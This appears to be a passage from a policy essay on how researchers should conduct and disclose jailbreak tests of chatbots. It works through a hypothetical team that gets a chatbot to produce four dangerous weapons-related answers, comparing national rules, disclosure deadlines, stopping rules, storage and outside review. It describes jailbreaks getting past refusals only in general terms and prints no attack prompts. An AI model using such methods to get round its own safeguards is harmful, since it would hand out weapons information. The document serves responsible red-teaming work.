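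The American definitions require conduct designed to "avoid any harm," which is hard to apply here because the four answers are both the team's most important result and the most dangerous thing it has. On a strict reading, nobody could test whether a chatbot gives out weapons advice, because a successful test produces that advice. On a loose reading, the team passes however badly it stores the logs, because text on one laptop harms nobody. Companies can also stretch the phrase in their own favor. IBM's version requires researchers to avoid harm to individuals, the public "and IBM," so the company could object to a test that is only bad for its business.

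The rules differ most on disclosure. Suppose the team reports to the developer on the last day of testing and publishes eight weeks later. This would break no deadline in either American text. In Belgium, the team's first report would be almost two weeks late, and the team would need the center's consent to publish details. Under the EU code, an accepted evaluator could normally publish after six weeks. Someone who had signed OpenAI's NDA might have to wait indefinitely.

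### If the four answers are illegal images

Now suppose the chatbot also makes pictures, and the four dangerous answers are child sexual abuse images. The team's good intent helped in most rows of the table, but it does little here because the protections in the table are for hacking, copyright and contract claims.

Four images are too many for the US possession defense, which covers at most two. A team that stopped after the first would be within that limit but would still have made the image.

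Unless it gets a license under a scheme like Britain's, the team should leave these requests out of the study entirely.

### If the developer doesn't reply for 90 days

Suppose the team in the original case reports the jailbreak and hears nothing for 90 days, as could realistically happen. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025), a study of email assistants built on language models, researchers reported flaws to 67 vendors, and 22 acknowledged them. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), which examined 264 AI companies, found that some had no public channel for reporting flaws.

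In Belgium, a team that waited 90 days for the company and then asked the center for permission to publish might have to wait another 90 days. Under the EU code, the period starts on the day the company learns of the findings, so a company that doesn't read its email could dispute the date.

Even if the developer replied, it might not fix the safeguard. The email researchers obtained 16 entries in the public catalog of software flaws, but the flaws were still unfixed at publication, so they withheld the catalog numbers to make vulnerable products harder to find. The chatbot team could similarly publish its success rate and withhold its prompts. The developer's silence is a good reason to tell the public that the safeguard fails, but it doesn't make the four answers safer to print.

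### If the method works on five other models

The team now has six developers to warn, so "notify the vendor" becomes a substantial task. Checking that the method transfers could also produce more dangerous answers. If the team sent all 200 requests to each of the other five models and those models failed at the same rate, it would collect another 20.

*What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) sets a better example. Its researchers studied PDF files that show one text to people and another to AI systems. They reported the problem to all seven vendors whose systems they tested, used harmless fabricated documents as proof, and sent only the queries they needed. Their task was easier because they had no refusals to get past. But the jailbreak team could also check whether its jailbreak transferred by using harmless questions that the models refuse.

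Waiting for all six developers to fix the problem would rarely work. If each had an independent 70% chance of fixing it within 90 days, the chance that all six would do so would be only 12% (0.7^6). Each extra recipient could also leak the method. A common deadline makes more sense than waiting for the slowest company, and Belgium's center could help coordinate it.

### If the weights are open

Suppose instead that the developer has released the model's weights and the team runs a copy on its own computer. Permission is no longer a serious problem, because the team acquired the software lawfully and attacked nobody else's machine. But rules that depend on a repair, such as Portugal's deadline for deleting data, stop working, because nobody can patch the copies people already have.

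The requirement to "promote security" is also hard to apply here. Publishing the prompt would let companies that host the model filter it, but would also let attackers use it on every unfiltered copy. The word "primarily" doesn't tell the team how to weigh these effects. Someone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, so the prompt is less useful to a determined attacker than it would be against a closed chatbot, though the four answers are just as dangerous in either case.

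*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reports tests of five open-weight models, one of which wrote a narrative about making ricin. The paper includes only an abridged version of that text, and the team chose not to release the models' raw answers publicly. Other researchers and the affected developers' safety teams can request them, and the team promised to notify the developers before any release. The team also tested only models it had permission to attack, even though this narrowed the study.

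### The least dangerous proof

A better rule than "avoid any harm" is to use the least dangerous evidence that would still prove the point. The team could often stop the chatbot after a few lines, which is enough to show that it didn't refuse, but they couldn't tell from those lines whether the rest of the answer would be any good.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure this safely. They made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, then used jailbreaks to get past the refusals and checked the answers. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the model's normal accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

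(normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

If a model normally gets 90% of the questions right but only 45% under the jailbreak, the tax is 50%. The researchers found taxes ranging from almost nothing to 92%, even among jailbreaks that prevented refusals about equally well. Counting non-refusals can therefore badly exaggerate how useful a jailbreak is to an attacker.

This design also suits chatbots that outsiders can't retrain. Nikolić and colleagues reworded ordinary math problems to mention things like bombs, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused about 93% of them. A newer chatbot may recognize that the problems are harmless and answer them. The team would then have to instruct it to refuse a subject.

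Biologists use substitutes too. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices with the steps for making a virus. Their 153 participants worked with adeno-associated virus, which isn't known to cause disease.

Substitutes can mislead, though. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that a lower score on a multiple-choice test that stands in for dangerous knowledge doesn't prove a model has lost that knowledge. A developer could also object that a jailbreak that works on arithmetic might fail on nerve agents. The team can answer this by measuring mostly with harmless questions and sending a few real ones to check that the result carries over. A small team can manage this because Nikolić and colleagues have published their test questions, but it can't manage a laboratory trial. Hong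 and colleagues ran 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

### Stopping rules

Before testing starts, the team should decide when to stop. One sensible rule is to stop sending real requests after 50, or earlier if an answer contains usable detail, and then continue with harmless ones.

Stopping early makes the estimated success rate less precise. The usual margin of error on a 15% success rate is 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / n), where n is the number of requests. That is about 5 percentage points either way for 200 requests, 7 for 100 and 10 for 50. The expected number of dangerous answers is four for 200 requests, two for 100 and one for 50. A statistician could fairly object that 10 points is a lot, and that stopping because of a particular answer biases the estimate. The team should publish its stopping rule so that readers can allow for this.

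Whether the extra precision is worth it depends on its purpose. A developer deciding whether to fix the safeguard would probably make the same decision at 8% as at 20%. A researcher comparing two similar defenses may need hundreds of requests, and such studies should rely most on harmless questions.

### Storage and deletion

Existing guidance on handling outputs mostly addresses other dangers. In *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research*, Kirk, Birhane and colleagues (2022) focus on material such as hate speech and misinformation. They recommend briefing everyone beforehand, checking on them regularly, and offering psychological support. They also recommend that programmers use dummy text while building software, so that fewer people see the real material, and that papers contain as few examples as possible, with a warning at least a page before them. They provide a checklist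 called HarmCheck, but note that child abuse and terrorist material probably needs extra safeguards.

Most of this advice would help the chatbot team, since reading 200 exchanges about poisons and explosives is unpleasant. But the team also needs to encrypt the four answers, keep them off shared drives and email, and remove them from the working logs. It can analyze the results using a spreadsheet that records only whether each request succeeded and how dangerous the answer was.

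The deletion date should depend on something that is sure to happen, not on a repair. The team could delete the four answers 30 days after an outside expert confirms the grades, and within six months of the test at the latest. Both periods are suggestions.

Deletion makes the study harder to check, which is a serious problem because graders disagree about what counts as harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) examines these disagreements, and its researchers plan to release the model responses with a content warning so that others can repeat the work. The chatbot team could release the 26 harmless answers (87% of the total) after someone has checked them. For the other four, readers would have to trust the team and the outside expert. A developer that suspects fraud can check its own records of the conversations, if it still has them.

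Of these, only the psychological support is expensive. Kirk and colleagues suggest that labs that can't pay for counseling use a university's existing service or free public resources.

### Outside review before the riskiest tests

Someone outside the team should approve tests that could produce weapons information. University ethics boards may not cover these tests, because their job is to protect people who take part in research, and testing a chatbot need not involve any. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) examined 1,154 papers. Of the 1,038 that didn't involve human subjects, only 52 (5%) mentioned a review board. Nine papers mentioned wanting a review but having no access to one.

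Stanford has tried a different kind of board. According to *ESR* (2021), researchers there can't receive money from a major AI grant program until a panel has discussed their project's risks to society, including misuse. In surveys and interviews, 58% of the researchers felt the process had influenced their design, and all were willing to go through it again. People who depend on a panel for funding have a reason to be polite about it, but the 58% suggests the review was more than a formality. *Thorny Roses* (2023) proposes another review when researchers register their plans before a study.

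Hong and colleagues had both kinds of review. An ethics board approved their protocol, and a separate group of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing and authorized publication. Two funders each had a representative in that group, and one of those funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. A team whose results might embarrass a developer would want reviewers without ties to developers.

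Review can easily become something only large institutions can manage. A doctoral student may wait months for a board that knows little about chatbots, and a cautious board may refuse any study with "weapon" in the title. An independent researcher may have no board to ask. So the duty to seek review should cover only the riskiest requests. If 40 of the 200 concern biological or chemical weapons, the team can run the other 160 while a reviewer considers those 40. Universities could share a panel and open it to outsiders, with a deadline for decisions. If no reviewer is available, the team can still do the harmless version of the test.

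### Staged disclosure

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) divides results into three groups. The public should normally get the research question, the general method and the main findings. Trusted experts should get detailed methods and analysis. Specific weaknesses should go only to those who need to act on them, such as the developer, until someone fixes the problem or a preset period, such as 12 months, has passed.

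The chatbot team would therefore send the prompts to the developer immediately and publish the totals (200 requests, 30 answers, four of them dangerous) after the developer has had time to respond. It could publish the prompts once they no longer work, or after a review at 12 months. It should never publish the four dangerous answers. If they gave detailed help with a critical part of an attack, they would fit the examples of information hazards in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests.

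The Forum gives inconsistent advice about naming the model. It recommends revealing the model's identity if the public can already use it, since outside experts may then be able to reduce the risk. But it also recommends withholding the identity if the results show an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risks. A public chatbot with a working jailbreak meets both conditions. Naming it seems right once the developer has had a fair chance to act, because users and regulators can't respond to a warning about an unidentified product.

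Researchers should start with less detail than they think they can safely publish, because they can't take back what they publish. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of nonexistent software packages that AI models recommend, the researcher removed package names that an attacker could register and use to distribute malicious code, but earlier versions of the paper had already included some of them.

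Withholding details is also no substitute for warning people. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers on AI agents for hacking and found that half released code or prompts. The other 27 withheld them and took no other concrete precaution. A team that keeps its prompts secret but never contacts the developer leaves the weakness in place for others to find.

Tiered access can also come to favor insiders. A small team might have to give its best results to a trusted network that won't let it join. It would help to publish the criteria for admission and to promise that any competent applicant can inspect the material under supervision.

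### Fixed thresholds and case-by-case judgment

Each of these criteria could be a fixed number or a matter of judgment. With a fixed number, testers know in advance what is allowed, which matters most to people who can't afford a lawyer. A fixed number is also harder for a company to interpret in its own favor. But it doesn't reflect how dangerous a finding is; for example, one good recipe for a nerve agent is worse than 50 bad ones for a smoke bomb.

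Thresholds work badly when people disagree about what counts toward them. A rule of stopping at the first usable answer would end the real requests after about 50 on average if the team's grader finds four usable answers in 200, but after about 22 if a stricter grader would count nine.

Whether an answer is "usable" depends partly on the user and the task, so experts can't settle every disagreement by reading more carefully. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in the laboratory, where 5.2% of novices with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial could have missed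 a real benefit, and its models date from mid-2025. Even so, an answer that helps someone on a written test may not get them through the practical work.

It makes sense to set fixed limits for things anyone can count, such as the number of real requests, the days until the first report and the date of deletion. People with relevant expertise should decide whether an answer is dangerous and when to release a prompt. If the team can't find an expert in time, it should treat the answer as dangerous, since a mistake would then only make the paper less informative.

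### The same study with the new criteria

Suppose the team starts again with 50 real requests approved by a reviewer and 150 harmless questions that the chatbot has instructions to refuse. The team cuts off each real answer after a few lines and tells the developer about the first success the next morning. At the old rates, the team should get seven or eight real answers. About one of them would have been dangerous in full, and the cutoff makes the team less likely to obtain the whole text.

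This version does better under most of the rules. In Belgium, the team would have a good argument that it did no more than necessary, if it also told the center within 24 hours and sent both full reports within 72 hours. If the developer has adopted HackerOne's text, the report brings the team under that text's protection. An American prosecutor would see clear precautions. The paper would be weaker in one respect, because the team could no longer say that 2% of requests produced usable instructions.

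The team would still fail under OpenAI's bounty and probably under the EU code, because it lacks the developer's acceptance, and care does not replace that. The developer could also close the team's account after the tenth request, before the precautions had made any difference.
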